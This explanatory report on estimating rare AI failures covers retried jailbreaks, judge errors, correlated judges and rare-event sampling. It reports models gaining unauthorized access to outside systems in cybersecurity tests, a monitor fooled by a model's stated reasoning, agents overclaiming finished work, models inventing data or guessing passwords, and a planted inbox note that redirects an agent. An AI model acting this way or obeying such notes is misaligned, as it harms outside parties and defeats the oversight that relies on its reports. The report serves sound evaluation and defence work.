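Attacks on the best current models have a low chance of succeeding in a single attempt. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for harmful capabilities, runs the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often an attack seeking help with chemical or biological weapons breaks a model's safeguards in one attempt. In the November 2026 results, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 1.4 percent for chemical weapons and 2.9 percent for biological weapons. Google's Gemini 4 Neon had rates of 5.7 and 6.2 percent.

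An average success rate of 1.4 percent per attempt can produce very different results after 100 attempts. If every request has that rate and the attempts are independent, at least one attempt will succeed for about 76 percent of requests (1 − 0.986¹⁰⁰). If 1.4 percent of requests always succeed and the rest never do, retrying leaves the share of requests that succeed at 1.4 percent. The table adds two intermediate cases from the Beta model, both with an average rate of 1.4 percent.

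| How the rate varies between requests | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same rate for every request | 13% | 76% | over 99.9% |
| Moderate variation (α = 1) | 12% | 59% | 93% |
| Wide variation (α = 0.1) | 9% | 24% | 40% |
| A few requests always succeed | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |

About 7 percent of requests have a rate below 0.1 percent if variation is moderate, compared with about 64 percent if it is wide. The older experiments suggest that most models fall somewhere between these extremes, but they can't show where GPT-6.2 Astra falls.

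Retries could even change the ranking of models. Gemini 4 Neon's single-attempt rate for chemical weapons is four times GPT-6.2 Astra's. But if Neon's failures all come from a few requests that always succeed, while Astra's are spread thinly across many requests, an attacker with 100 attempts would do far better against Astra. The published rates neither suggest this nor rule it out. Checking would require the number of successes on each request.

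### What counts as an attempt

It also matters whether an attempt is one message or a whole conversation. Gray Swan's chemical and biological tests include single-turn attacks, which use one message, and multi-turn attacks, which use several. The tracker's summary gives the chance of a break "within one attempt" but leaves unclear whether a ten-message conversation counts as one attempt or ten. If it counts as one, 100 attempts could mean 1,000 messages.

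In the Arena, a series of public competitions that Gray Swan runs to collect new attacks, each user message counts as an attempt. The tracker lists 157,308 breaks in 5.7 million attempts, or 2.8 percent. The attempts came from 4,508 people, who sent an average of about 1,260 messages each. If every message had a 2.8 percent chance of success, a person who sent that many would almost certainly succeed, but only 1,179 people ever did. This may be partly because many sent just a few messages. Skill probably matters too, so the average rate could be far too low for the best attackers and far too high for the rest.

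Cisco's report *proprietary problems* shows how much success rates can depend on whether an attack takes one turn or several. Single-turn attacks succeeded against GPT-5.4 2.74 percent of the time, and multi-turn attacks 24.68 percent. For Gemini 3 Pro, the figures were 18.10 and 73.35 percent. Eight of the 15 models had a gap of more than 15 percentage points, and for some of them the single-turn attacks worked better. Applying the formula for N attempts to a single-turn rate assumes that the attacker starts over after every message, but a real attacker may build on the previous reply.

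The attempts must also differ from one another. Zhang and colleagues found that they had mistakenly sent an identical prompt 100 times to a model with its temperature at zero and a fixed random seed, so the 100 attempts were in effect one attempt repeated. They raised the temperature, reran the experiments, and checked how many distinct responses each request produced. In the main tests, typically 97 to 100 percent of the responses to a request were distinct. They recommend this check to other evaluators, although a defense that always returns the same refusal will fail it even when the sampling is set up correctly.

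If the attempts do differ, an evaluator can calculate the success rate for any smaller N without running new tests. When k of M stored attempts at a request succeeded, the chance that a random selection of N includes at least one success is

1 − C(M − k, N)/C(M, N)

If two of 100 attempts on a request succeed, an attacker limited to ten attempts would succeed about 19 percent of the time. The evaluator then averages this figure over all requests. A gate that discards unrepeated successes makes this calculation impossible because it removes the number of successes.

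### The price of retrying

Defenders of a gate can reply that nobody has unlimited attempts, and that retries cost money and bring diminishing returns. Hughes and colleagues calculated that, including the judge, 100 attempts against Claude 3.5 Sonnet would cost about $14, 1,000 would cost $135 and 10,000 would cost $1,352. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 attempts raised the success rate by 15 percentage points, or about 24 more of the 159 requests. The success rate at 10,000 attempts is a poor measure of how often an attacker who would give up after ten would succeed.

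Some evaluators measure the price of an attack directly. In July 2026, the research organization FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably enough to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. This kind of test accounts for both the reliability of a jailbreak and the attacker's search for a prompt. The results also suggest that cost alone is a weak deterrent for some models.

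Detection may be a stronger one. A hundred similar requests for weapon instructions are easier to notice than one, and a developer can suspend the account that sent them. Suppose each attempt has a chance p of succeeding and a separate chance d of getting the account suspended. The chance that the attacker succeeds before losing the account is

p/(p + d)

If p is 1.4 percent and d is 5 percent, the attacker's chance of success is about 22 percent, compared with 76 percent for an attacker who can make 100 attempts undisturbed. But the attacker may open new accounts, as the people curl banned did. With five accounts, the chance rises to 71 percent. The developer therefore has to recognize the same attacker across accounts or stop the model from giving harmful answers.

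*State of Jailbreaks*, a FAR.AI talk, says that models have become harder to break because companies invested in measures such as separate classifiers that flag harmful exchanges, not because the models became more capable. For one model, finding a jailbreak for a narrow set of biological requests took about five hours. The speaker still considered all the models vulnerable.

Severity ratings let evaluators account for the attacker's effort without dropping a finding. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks in November 2026. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) compares it to CVSS, the standard scoring system for software vulnerabilities. A jailbreak that needs thousands of attempts would presumably score lower for ease of deployment than one that works every time, but it would still get a score.

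The argument for counting one success also assumes that the attacker can recognize it. Someone who tricks an agent into sending money will know when the money arrives, but someone who lacks the expertise to make a weapon may be unable to tell correct instructions from plausible nonsense and could easily stop at a wrong answer. For such requests, a success that an expert judge finds among 10,000 outputs may overstate what a novice could use.

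Limits on retries don't work everywhere. An attacker who downloads an open model can run it privately, with no account to suspend. In a prompt injection, the attacker may not need to attack the same system twice, because every agent that reads the planted text is another attempt. An injection that works one time in five would probably fail OpenAI's 50 percent threshold, but if ten agents read it, the chance that at least one follows it is 89 percent.

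## Is a failure seen once real or a judging error?

Evaluators who multiply failure rates by usage, or who count every success an attacker gets, assume that the outputs they count are real failures. Defenders of reproducibility gates often doubt this because they suspect that a failure that appears only once is usually the judge's mistake. The arithmetic supports them for very rare failures, but rerunning the prompt won't necessarily show whether a failure was real.

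### Why a lone flag deserves doubt

Suppose a model fails in 1 run out of 10,000, and the judge catches 90 percent of failures but wrongly flags 1 clean run in 1,000. In a million runs, the model will fail about 100 times, and the judge will flag about 90 of those failures. It will also flag about 1,000 of the 999,900 clean runs. Only about 90 of the 1,090 flagged runs, or 8 percent, are real failures.

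Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, gives the same answer for any rates. With p for the failure rate, s for the judge's detection rate and f for its false-alarm rate, the probability that a flag is real is

P(real, given a flag) = ps / [ps + (1 − p)f]

The share of flags that are real depends heavily on p, the rate at which the model fails. With the same judge, 90 percent of flags would be real if the model failed in 1 run out of 100, but only about half would be real if it failed in 1 run out of 900. A single flag is therefore much weaker evidence of a rare failure than of a common one.

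### Reading the output again

Suppose a second judge reads each of the 1,090 flagged outputs. It catches 90 percent of real failures, wrongly flags 1 percent of clean outputs and errs independently of the first judge. It would confirm 81 of the 90 real failures and about 10 of the 1,000 false alarms. The share of real failures would rise from 8 percent of the flagged outputs to 89 percent of the confirmed ones.

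The second reading is so informative because a real failure is 90 times as likely as a clean output to be flagged again (a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.01). After the first reading, the odds were about 11 to 1 against a flagged output being a real failure. Multiplying by 90 makes them about 8 to 1 in favor.

The check takes only 1,090 readings for a million runs. It rejects nine real failures, which an evaluator could keep on file as disputed. The second reader can also be a person, as in the Best-of-N experiments, where researchers read every flagged output.

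### Running the prompt again

A rerun can be clean even if the first output was a real failure. The evidence a rerun gives about the first output depends on how failures and judging errors are distributed over prompts. The comparison below is derived from the rates assumed above and is not a published finding.

If every prompt is equally likely to cause a failure and equally likely to fool the judge, the chance that the judge flags a rerun is

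ps + (1 − p)f = 0.109 percent

This chance is the same whether the first flag was right or wrong, because the first run doesn't affect the second. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the share of real flags stays at 8 percent whatever the rerun shows. A 1-of-10 rule would discard about 99 percent of the 1,090 flags. Of the 12 or so it kept, on average only one would have started as a real failure, which is the same share as before the rerun.

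The table compares this case with three others. Concentrated failures come from 1 prompt in 5,000, which produces a failure half the time. Concentrated judging errors come from 1 prompt in 1,000, on which the judge flags every clean answer. For example, it might flag any answer to a chemistry teacher's question about chlorine. The overall rates are the same in every row.

| Failures | Judging errors | Chance of a second flag if the first was real | Chance of a second flag if the first was false | Share real after a second flag |
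|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | Spread | 0.11% | 0.11% | 8% |
| Concentrated | Spread | 45% | 0.10% | 97% |
| Spread | Concentrated | 0.11% | 100% | 0.01% |
| Concentrated | Concentrated | 45% | 100% | 4% |

If real failures are concentrated and judging errors are spread out, a second flag on a rerun is even stronger evidence of a real failure than a second reading. A clean rerun is weaker evidence, lowering the share of flags that are real from 8 to about 5 percent.

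If the judge makes the same mistake on the same prompt every time, reruns are misleading. When real failures are spread across prompts, a 1-of-10 rule would keep all 1,000 or so false alarms and most likely none of the 90 real failures. Even when real failures are concentrated, a second flag makes it less likely that the first was real.

Evaluators rarely know in advance which row applies. Successful jailbreak prompts in the Best-of-N experiments worked again about 20 percent of the time, so failures of that kind are concentrated enough for reruns to help. An agent that leaks a document once in 10,000 tasks, with no attacker, could be in any row. It therefore makes sense to re-read the stored output to decide whether the failure happened, then rerun the prompt to find out how often it happens.

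### How often judges are wrong

The false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 is optimistic. Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, measured how much the choice of judge affects results from Garak, a popular open-source tool that sends prepared attacks to a model and reports the share that succeed. They ran 25 categories of attack against three models, three times each, and stored about 23,000 prompts with their responses. They then had the same responses judged by both Garak's own checks, most of which look for keywords or text patterns, and the language model Grok 4.1.

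Garak's checks and Grok judged identical responses, so only the judging can explain their disagreements. They disagreed on more than 5 percent of responses in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six. Erez and colleagues report that attack success rates could shift by up to 33 percent in either direction depending on the judge. Using GPT-5.2 as the reference, they estimated that Garak's checks were right 72 percent of the time in the unstable categories and Grok 89 percent. The reference is also imperfect, since it agreed with a human reader on 93 percent of 200 responses.

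Garak's judging errors were highly concentrated in one category, where its checks matched the reference only 2 percent of the time. A text-matching rule gives the same verdict whenever the same pattern appears, so a rerun that produced a similar answer would have repeated the error.

Language models used as safety judges seem to raise false alarms much more often than they miss failures. In an audit for *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on protecting models that take audio input, people labeled 500 outputs without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge had wrongly flagged 43 of 314 safe outputs (13.7 percent) and missed three of 186 unsafe ones. In an audit of 855 pairs of responses, *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of agents with long-term memory, reports 112 false alarms and two misses for the responses that drew on memory.

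Safety tests contain far more borderline material than ordinary traffic, so a judge should raise fewer false alarms in normal use. But if the 13.7 percent false-alarm rate did apply there, and the model failed once in 10,000 runs, only about one flag in 1,400 would be a real failure.

A judge can also give different verdicts on the same pair of answers. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two small OpenAI models to choose the better of two answers, 50 times for each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6 percent of the verdicts differed from the judge's own majority verdict, though about a third of the tasks produced no disagreement. Setting the temperature to zero reduced the inconsistency but, unlike in the Qualcomm jailbreak study, did not remove it. The test was hard because the answers were deliberately close in quality.

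Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, found a much more consistent judge. They asked coding agents to review sets of files and checked whether the agents admitted to skipping some. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the reports from 774 incomplete reviews eight times each, and all eight verdicts agreed for 91.1 percent of the reports. The judge had a list of the files each agent had opened, so its question was fairly narrow. This agreement rules out random inconsistency as the main source of error, but the judge could still have made the same mistake all eight times.

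### Second readings in a working system

MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, had the problem that defenders of a gate describe. In *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026) report that the company's judges flagged about 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations over six months. A second model re-examined every flag and did not corroborate 94 percent of them. It may have been wrong about some of these, but it reduced the number of flags to investigate to about 8,400.

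The company then changed its system so that one judge model reads the same output up to five times, depending on the type of failure. A flag reaches the main queue only if every reading agrees. The system repeats only the judging and does not regenerate the output, so a failure that the tested model produces only once can still reach the queue. The system also records split verdicts, which an analyst can look at later.

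On a test set of 2,482 cases, the old system raised 4,002 flags, of which 24 (0.6 percent) were real. The new one raised 88, of which 43 (49 percent) were real. The team also wrote 570 examples of severe failures to check that the stricter rule didn't miss them, and the new system caught them all.

Repeated reading can't be credited with all of the improvement, because Rohlfs and colleagues also rewrote the judges' instructions and changed some of the judge models. Five of the 21 judges still read each output only once. The severe examples were also deliberately unambiguous, so they don't show how many subtle failures the new system misses.

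### Do two judges err independently?

The rise from 8 to 89 percent depends on the two judges raising false alarms independently. But real judges often make the same mistakes, even when different companies built them.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers with trusted labels. Each model picked the better answer 91 to 93 percent of the time. But they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have, and the correlation between their errors was 0.56. With an error rate of 8 percent, that correlation implies that when one judge is wrong, another is also wrong about 60 percent of the time.

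Choosing between two answers is a different task from flagging rare failures, so the number may not apply here. If it did, the second judge in the example would repeat about 600 of the 1,000 false alarms instead of 10, and the second reading would raise the share of flags that are real from 8 percent to only about 12 percent.

Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. If k judges have an average error correlation of ρ, a common formula for the equivalent number of independent judges is

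k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families as judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, using 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than three independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent if their errors had been independent. Some questions are ambiguous even to people, but on questions where at least 80 percent of human readers agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones.

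A weaker judge may make more independent errors without being more useful. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open models. But the small models were wrong roughly a third of the time, so they would dismiss many real failures and confirm many false ones.

Safety judges also share blind spots. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labeled 6,642 outputs that an automated judge had already flagged as harmful, all from attacks on four open models. Other judges that read these outputs therefore acted as second readers. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, four widely used safety judges did little better than guessing. A second reader that was right 57 percent of the time on both harmful and harmless outputs would raise the share of real flags in the example from 8 to only about 11 percent.

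The judges also tended to fail on the same outputs. When every other judge was wrong, the remaining judge was much less accurate than usual, with accuracy as low as 17 percent. A verdict could therefore be wrong even when nearly all the judges agreed on it.

Judges did much better in *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025), where a majority vote of five general-purpose models matched the consensus of three human readers on 92.2 percent of 500 randomly sampled responses. That sample must have included many easy cases, while the *Coin Flip* outputs had all been flagged already. An evaluator measuring a second reader's accuracy should test it on flagged outputs, because a random sample will probably overstate it.

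Shared blind spots can also hide failures from every judge. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) covers agents that report success on a task they haven't completed. On one benchmark, none of five judge models, given various instructions, scored above 0.65 at telling these cases from real successes, even with a full description of the task. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. Re-reading flagged outputs doesn't recover such failures, because no judge flags them.

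People are probably better second readers than another model. Kohli estimates that panels of human readers contain roughly twice as many independent opinions as the panel of models. A person can't read a million outputs but may be able to read the 91 left after two automated readings.

### Rare events in Anthropic's records

Some rare failures leave enough evidence in the logs that nobody has to reproduce them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 stored test runs. The company used the transcripts to identify three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to the real systems of outside organizations. The incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500.

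If every run had carried that risk, ten reruns would have reproduced an incident only 0.04 percent of the time, and a 1-of-10 rule would almost certainly have discarded all six. The risk was probably more concentrated, because four of the six runs came from the same test. Repeating that test might well have produced another incident, but the other two incidents each appeared in a single run.

Logs are particularly good evidence here because they record each command and the other system's reply. Whether a model broke into a server is a more factual question than whether an answer is harmful, so a second reader is less likely to misjudge it.

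The review also missed a fourth incident, which Anthropic reported in a September follow-up and which brought the total to seven runs. The first search had overlooked the set of transcripts containing it. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for simple signs of outside access and had its model Claude read the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This second search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. The company cautions that it relied heavily on automated graders and could not check all their verdicts by hand.

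Stored records are also no use until someone reads them. Rep. Casar's office in the US House of Representatives complained in a letter that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for roughly three months. The fourth incident, from January, came to light in August.

Anthropic later used reruns to study how the models tend to behave. In one incident, the model stopped its attack after realizing that the target was real. When researchers restarted it from points partway through the transcript, it usually continued the attack. The original transcript accurately recorded what happened, but it gave too favorable an impression of what the model would usually do.

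The investigation also suggests a way to make a second reading more independent. When Anthropic tested one of its monitoring systems on an incident, it flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions, because the monitor accepted the model's written reasoning that they were allowed. It flagged about 50 percent when it couldn't see that reasoning. A second reader may therefore catch more if it sees different evidence from the first, even if both use the same model.

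### Faults outside the model

Even when two readers agree that an output is harmful, they can be wrong to blame the model. Suppose a tester forgets to reset the inbox between runs, and an earlier test left a note telling the agent to forward all contracts to an outside address. The next agent obeys the note. The leak is real, but it is weak evidence of how often the agent would leak a document from a clean inbox.

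Even a very rare fault can matter when the failure is equally rare. Suppose such leftovers cause a leak in another 1 in 10,000 runs, and the two judges confirm these leaks as often as real failures. In a million runs, the tester will have 81 confirmed leaks that the model caused on its own, 81 that the leftovers caused and 10 judging errors. The share the tester can fairly attribute to the model falls from 89 to 47 percent.

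The fault can also be in the judge's software. An outside supplier upgraded one of MagicSchool's judge models, and the pass rate for factual accuracy fell from 97 to 11 percent in one day. According to Rohlfs and colleagues, the products had not become less accurate, but establishing this took real effort. A rerun with the new judge would have reproduced most of the false failures, while scoring old outputs with both versions of the judge would have exposed the change.

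The service that runs a model can also affect how often it fails. Smyth and colleagues ran the same version of the open model DeepSeek V4 Flash 50 times through each of two hosting companies. On one service, the model missed 61 percent of the defects they had planted in the files, compared with 42 percent on the other. The study doesn't identify the cause, but an evaluator who saw a failure on one service and reran the prompt on the other would be testing a somewhat different system.

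Some faults do justify a rerun. Eight of Smyth and colleagues' runs ended without delivering a review, so the researchers reran each one with the same provider and got a complete review every time. They reported the replacements and calculated that including them changed no overall result by more than half a percentage point. Without that disclosure, readers could not have known whether the missing reviews were technical faults or failures by the agent.

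Broken test environments can also provoke behavior that a model would otherwise show less often. In some of Anthropic's training tasks, flaws in simulated websites made the intended solution unavailable, and models responded by inventing data or guessing many passwords. The behavior was real and worth recording, but its rate in those tasks is a poor estimate of the rate on websites that work.

Rerunning a test in the same faulty environment may reproduce the failure every time, so the failure can pass even a 10-of-10 rule. To separate the model's part from the environment's, a tester can save a copy of the environment as it was at the start of the failed run, then compare repeated runs from that copy with runs from a clean one. If the agent leaks a contract in nine of ten runs with an old note in its inbox and in none of ten without it, the note is almost certainly the main cause.

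## Can rates too low to observe be estimated?

A perfect judge doesn't help if the test contains no failures. Deployment Simulation can't be expected to measure failures rarer than 1 in 200,000, yet a failure ten times rarer could still happen more than 1,000 times a day on ChatGPT. Defenders of reproducibility gates can argue that a rate nobody can measure shouldn't guide a decision. Whether they are right depends on how well evaluators can estimate such rates without waiting for failures to occur by chance.

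### The cost of counting

If a failure occurs at rate p, n runs will produce about np failures, and the standard error of the measured rate will be about 1/√(np) of the rate itself. Reducing that error to 10 percent of the rate takes about 100 failures, or 100/p runs. The costs below assume about 0.008 cents a run, which is roughly what Broadwater would have paid for short answers from small or old models.

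| Failure rate | Runs for a 10% error | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | $8 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 million | $840 |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 billion | $84,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 100 billion | $8.4 million |

For an agent task that costs a dollar, measuring a rate of 1 in 100,000 this way would cost $10 million.

An evaluator who does far fewer runs will usually see no failures. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that a count of zero doesn't show whether the rate is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

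In 2018, Uesato and colleagues found that random testing of simulated agents that drove cars or controlled humanoid bodies could miss catastrophic failures entirely, sometimes even when it used as much computing power as training. They instead used failures from weaker versions of each agent, which failed more often, to choose test situations for the final version. This found failures and estimated their rates orders of magnitude faster than random testing. Most later methods also test under conditions where the failure is more common, then correct the estimate for that choice.

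### Extending the trend among the riskiest prompts

Some prompts are much more likely than others to cause a failure, and differences in that likelihood can be informative even when a test produces no failures. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these differences to forecast how likely the prompts in a much larger set are to cause failures.

One method is to measure the prompt-level rate p of every test prompt, convert it to a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises, and rank the scores. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the highest score estimates the score that the top 1 in 1,000 prompts reach, and the tenth highest estimates the score that the top 1 in 100 reach. The next step is to plot the ten highest scores against the logarithms of these fractions, fit a straight line and extend it to rarer prompts.

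Suppose the top 1 in 100 prompts have rates of at least 1 in 1 million, and the top 1 in 1,000 have rates of at least 1 in 10,000. With natural logarithms, −log p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, or by a third. On a straight line through the scores, −log p falls by another third each time the prompts become ten times rarer.

| Share of prompts | −log p | Score | Prompt-level rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 | 13.8 | −2.63 | 0.0001% (measured) |
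| Top 1 in 1,000 | 9.2 | −2.22 | 0.01% (measured) |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 6.1 | −1.81 | 0.2% (forecast) |
| Top 1 in 100,000 | 4.1 | −1.41 | 1.7% (forecast) |

Running each test prompt once would almost certainly have shown no failures. But if users send 100,000 prompts, the worst one is forecast to have a failure rate of about 1.7 percent. Even if a tester saw that prompt fail, a 1-of-10 rule would discard the failure about 85 percent of the time.

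The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, which gives a straight line on this plot. −log p for the riskiest of n prompts then falls as a power of n, the same kind of curve that Hughes and colleagues found for repeated jailbreak attempts.

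### How well the trend holds

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for harmful instructions, with 100,000 machine-written prompts on each of 19 topics. The models, now old, were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base versions, which had not been trained as assistants. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest rate among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time when 900 prompts were used to forecast for 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

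The average error, however, was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If 72 percent of the forecasts were off by at most a factor of ten, the rest must have been off by an average factor of at least 3,000.

A developer may care more about the chance of at least one failure when each prompt is run once. Jones and colleagues used up to 1,000 test prompts to forecast this chance for as many as 500,000 prompts. With 1,000 test prompts, the forecasts were off by a factor of 20 on average.

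These tests also avoided the difficult step of measuring prompt-level rates as low as 1 in 1 million. Jones and colleagues calculated the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model. But a model can give the same instructions in many other words, so this probability is only a stand-in for the failure rate. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled 100 or 500 outputs per prompt and looked for a telltale keyword. The average error in the highest rate was only a factor of 1.5, but the rates in this test were high enough to measure by counting.

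A small error near the top of the test set can change the forecast a lot. In the example above, if the rate for the top 1 in 1,000 were 0.003 percent instead of 0.01 percent, the forecast for the top 1 in 100,000 would fall from 1.7 to 0.3 percent. If the rate were 0.03 percent, the forecast would rise to 6 percent. The real method uses ten points instead of two, but in a test of 1,000 prompts all ten lie between the top 1 in 100 and the top 1 in 1,000, so they can't show whether the line bends beyond that range.

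The line also has no ceiling, so as long as it slopes upward, the forecast for a large enough set of prompts will include a prompt that makes the model fail nearly every time. That may be wrong for many models, since Schaeffer and colleagues found ceilings on the success rates of even the easiest jailbreak requests. In one experiment, Jones and colleagues noticed that their forecasts were slightly too high, and more so the further they extrapolated.

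The largest extrapolation Jones and colleagues tested covered about three orders of magnitude. Extrapolating from 1,000 test prompts to a single day of ChatGPT messages would cover more than six. They think the line could extend that far, but their experiments don't establish it.

Finally, the forecast covers only prompts from the same source as the test prompts. If users find a new use for the model, or an attacker studies its refusals and writes better prompts, the riskiest prompts may be far worse than forecast. Testing more prompts from the original source won't correct this.

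### Sampling where failures gather

If failures gather in one part of the prompt set, an evaluator can test that part more heavily and correct for it afterward. This is *importance sampling*. Suppose real use produces prompt x with probability P(x), and the test draws it with probability Q(x). Each failure then counts as P(x)/Q(x) of a failure:

estimated rate = (1/N) Σ f(xᵢ) P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ), for i = 1 to N

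Here f(xᵢ) is 1 if run i fails and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose 1 percent of a company's invoices are in a foreign currency, and the inbox agent sends 0.1 percent of those to the wrong address but never misdirects the others. The overall failure rate is 1 in 100,000. In 100,000 ordinary runs, the evaluator would expect one failure but see none 37 percent of the time. If half the runs use foreign invoices, the evaluator would expect about 50 failures. Foreign invoices are 50 times as common in this test as in real use, so each failure counts as 1/50 of a failure. The estimate is 1 in 100,000 on average, with a standard error of about 14 percent of that rate.

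This works badly if the agent also fails in a way the evaluator doesn't know about. If the agent also misdirects 1 in 100,000 domestic invoices, the true overall rate is about twice as high. But the 50,000 domestic runs have a 61 percent chance of containing no failures. The evaluator would then report about half the true rate, with a misleadingly small margin of error.

### The cross-entropy method and "five nines"

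An evaluator who doesn't know which inputs are most likely to cause failures can search for them with the *cross-entropy method*. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, applied it to nine grade-school math problems with blanks for names and numbers, which gave about 100,000 versions of each problem. They began by filling the blanks at random. After each batch, they raised the probability of the values that appeared in the versions the model got wrong. After ten rounds, they used importance sampling to estimate the failure rate over all versions. They drew 10 to 50 percent of the final samples from the original random distribution, which limits how much weight any one failure can have in the estimate.

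The failures were systematic. On one problem, 81 percent of the errors by Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model, occurred when a particular blank held 35, and the model repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong. On another, 86 percent of the errors by a small Qwen math model occurred when a ratio of sugar to water ended in 1. The model kept converting cups to teaspoons, although the problem didn't call for it.

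The largest saving was a factor of 156, on the problem involving 35 × 43. No other combination of model and problem exceeded a factor of about 17, and a few settings were slightly worse than plain random sampling.

The saving also depended on the definition of a failure. Kim and colleagues took 16 answers to each version and counted a failure only if the majority vote was wrong or tied. With four answers, the same model and problem gave a saving of only 1.06. The 16-answer vote works much like an 8-of-16 rule, so a version that the model gets wrong 20 percent of the time counts as a failure less than 1 percent of the time. The method therefore saves most on failures that a reproducibility gate would keep anyway. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it may work less well on single answers, where more of the errors are random.

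"Five nines" means 99.999 percent reliability, or a failure rate of 1 in 100,000. The rates that Kim and colleagues highlight are higher, at 0.025 to 0.061 percent for three models on one problem. They excluded combinations with too few failures from the tests of savings. Where they saw no failures in a million samples, they could report only an upper bound of about 0.0005 percent. The cross-entropy method doesn't help in such cases because it needs observed failures to identify where they are concentrated.

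### Sampling from a deliberately unsafe model

Importance sampling also works on a single prompt, with different answers taking the place of different prompts. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, make an unsafe version of a model by adding a vector to its internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. The vector is the difference between the average activations for harmful and for safe examples. The altered model gives harmful answers more often, and each one counts in proportion to how likely the original model was to give it:

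weight = (probability under the original model)/(probability under the unsafe model)

Angell and colleagues tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. Their estimates generally matched those from direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They report that their method can estimate rates near 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. At that rate, 500 direct samples would have only a 5 percent chance of including a failure.

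The evidence is weaker at the low end of this range. Angell and colleagues compared their estimates with counts from 10,000 direct samples, which contain only one failure on average when the rate is 1 in 10,000. They also left out requests that produced no failures in the direct samples. Some of their estimates are far below 1 in 10,000, including one of 5 in 1 trillion, and 10,000 samples can't confirm a rate that low.

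A precise estimate for one wording may also be a poor guide to the rate for another. Angell and colleagues had a model reword each request 25 times, without trying to write a jailbreak. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated rate for Microsoft's Phi-4 was about 1 in 1 million in the original wording and 19 percent in the worst rewording. An attacker who tries a few phrasings could therefore quickly succeed with a request that looks almost perfectly safe in its original wording.

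Long answers are also a problem because the weight is a product of one ratio per token, so small differences compound. If the original model is 1 percent less likely than the unsafe one to choose each token, the weight is 0.6 after 50 tokens and about 10⁻²² after 5,000. A few answers with unusually large weights can then dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues reduce this problem by letting the evaluator switch back to the original model after the first part of an answer, which makes every later ratio 1.

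### Checking estimates down to one in a billion

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) train the unsafe version by changing the model's weights. Each round of training raises a score connected with the failure, while a penalty keeps the outputs reasonably close to the original model's. The training requires no examples of the failure, which are hard to get when it is very rare.

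To check rates as low as 1 in 1 billion, Yang and colleagues chose events whose probability they could calculate another way. Most were the appearance of a certain word in the next 10 to 50 tokens. At every step, the model computes a probability for that word even if it outputs a different one, so every run gives information about the rate.

The test used GPT-2 Small, an old model with about 120 million parameters. For rates between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, about 350 ten-token samples were typically enough to estimate the rate within a factor of ten 95 percent of the time. Direct sampling would have needed about 87 million samples. Training the altered model took another 38,400 runs per event, but even including that training, the method used about 1,750 times less compute.

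The advantage was smaller for more complicated events. It was a factor of 11 when the event was three given words appearing in any order, which had a rate of about 4 in 1 million. For some events that were more common, the method took more computation than direct sampling because of the training.

The score used in training also has to cover every way the failure can happen. If an evaluator wants to estimate how often an agent destroys important data, a score that rewards delete commands may help find many cases, but it could miss cases where the agent overwrites the files. The estimate would then be too low, and the evaluator would have no indication of the error.

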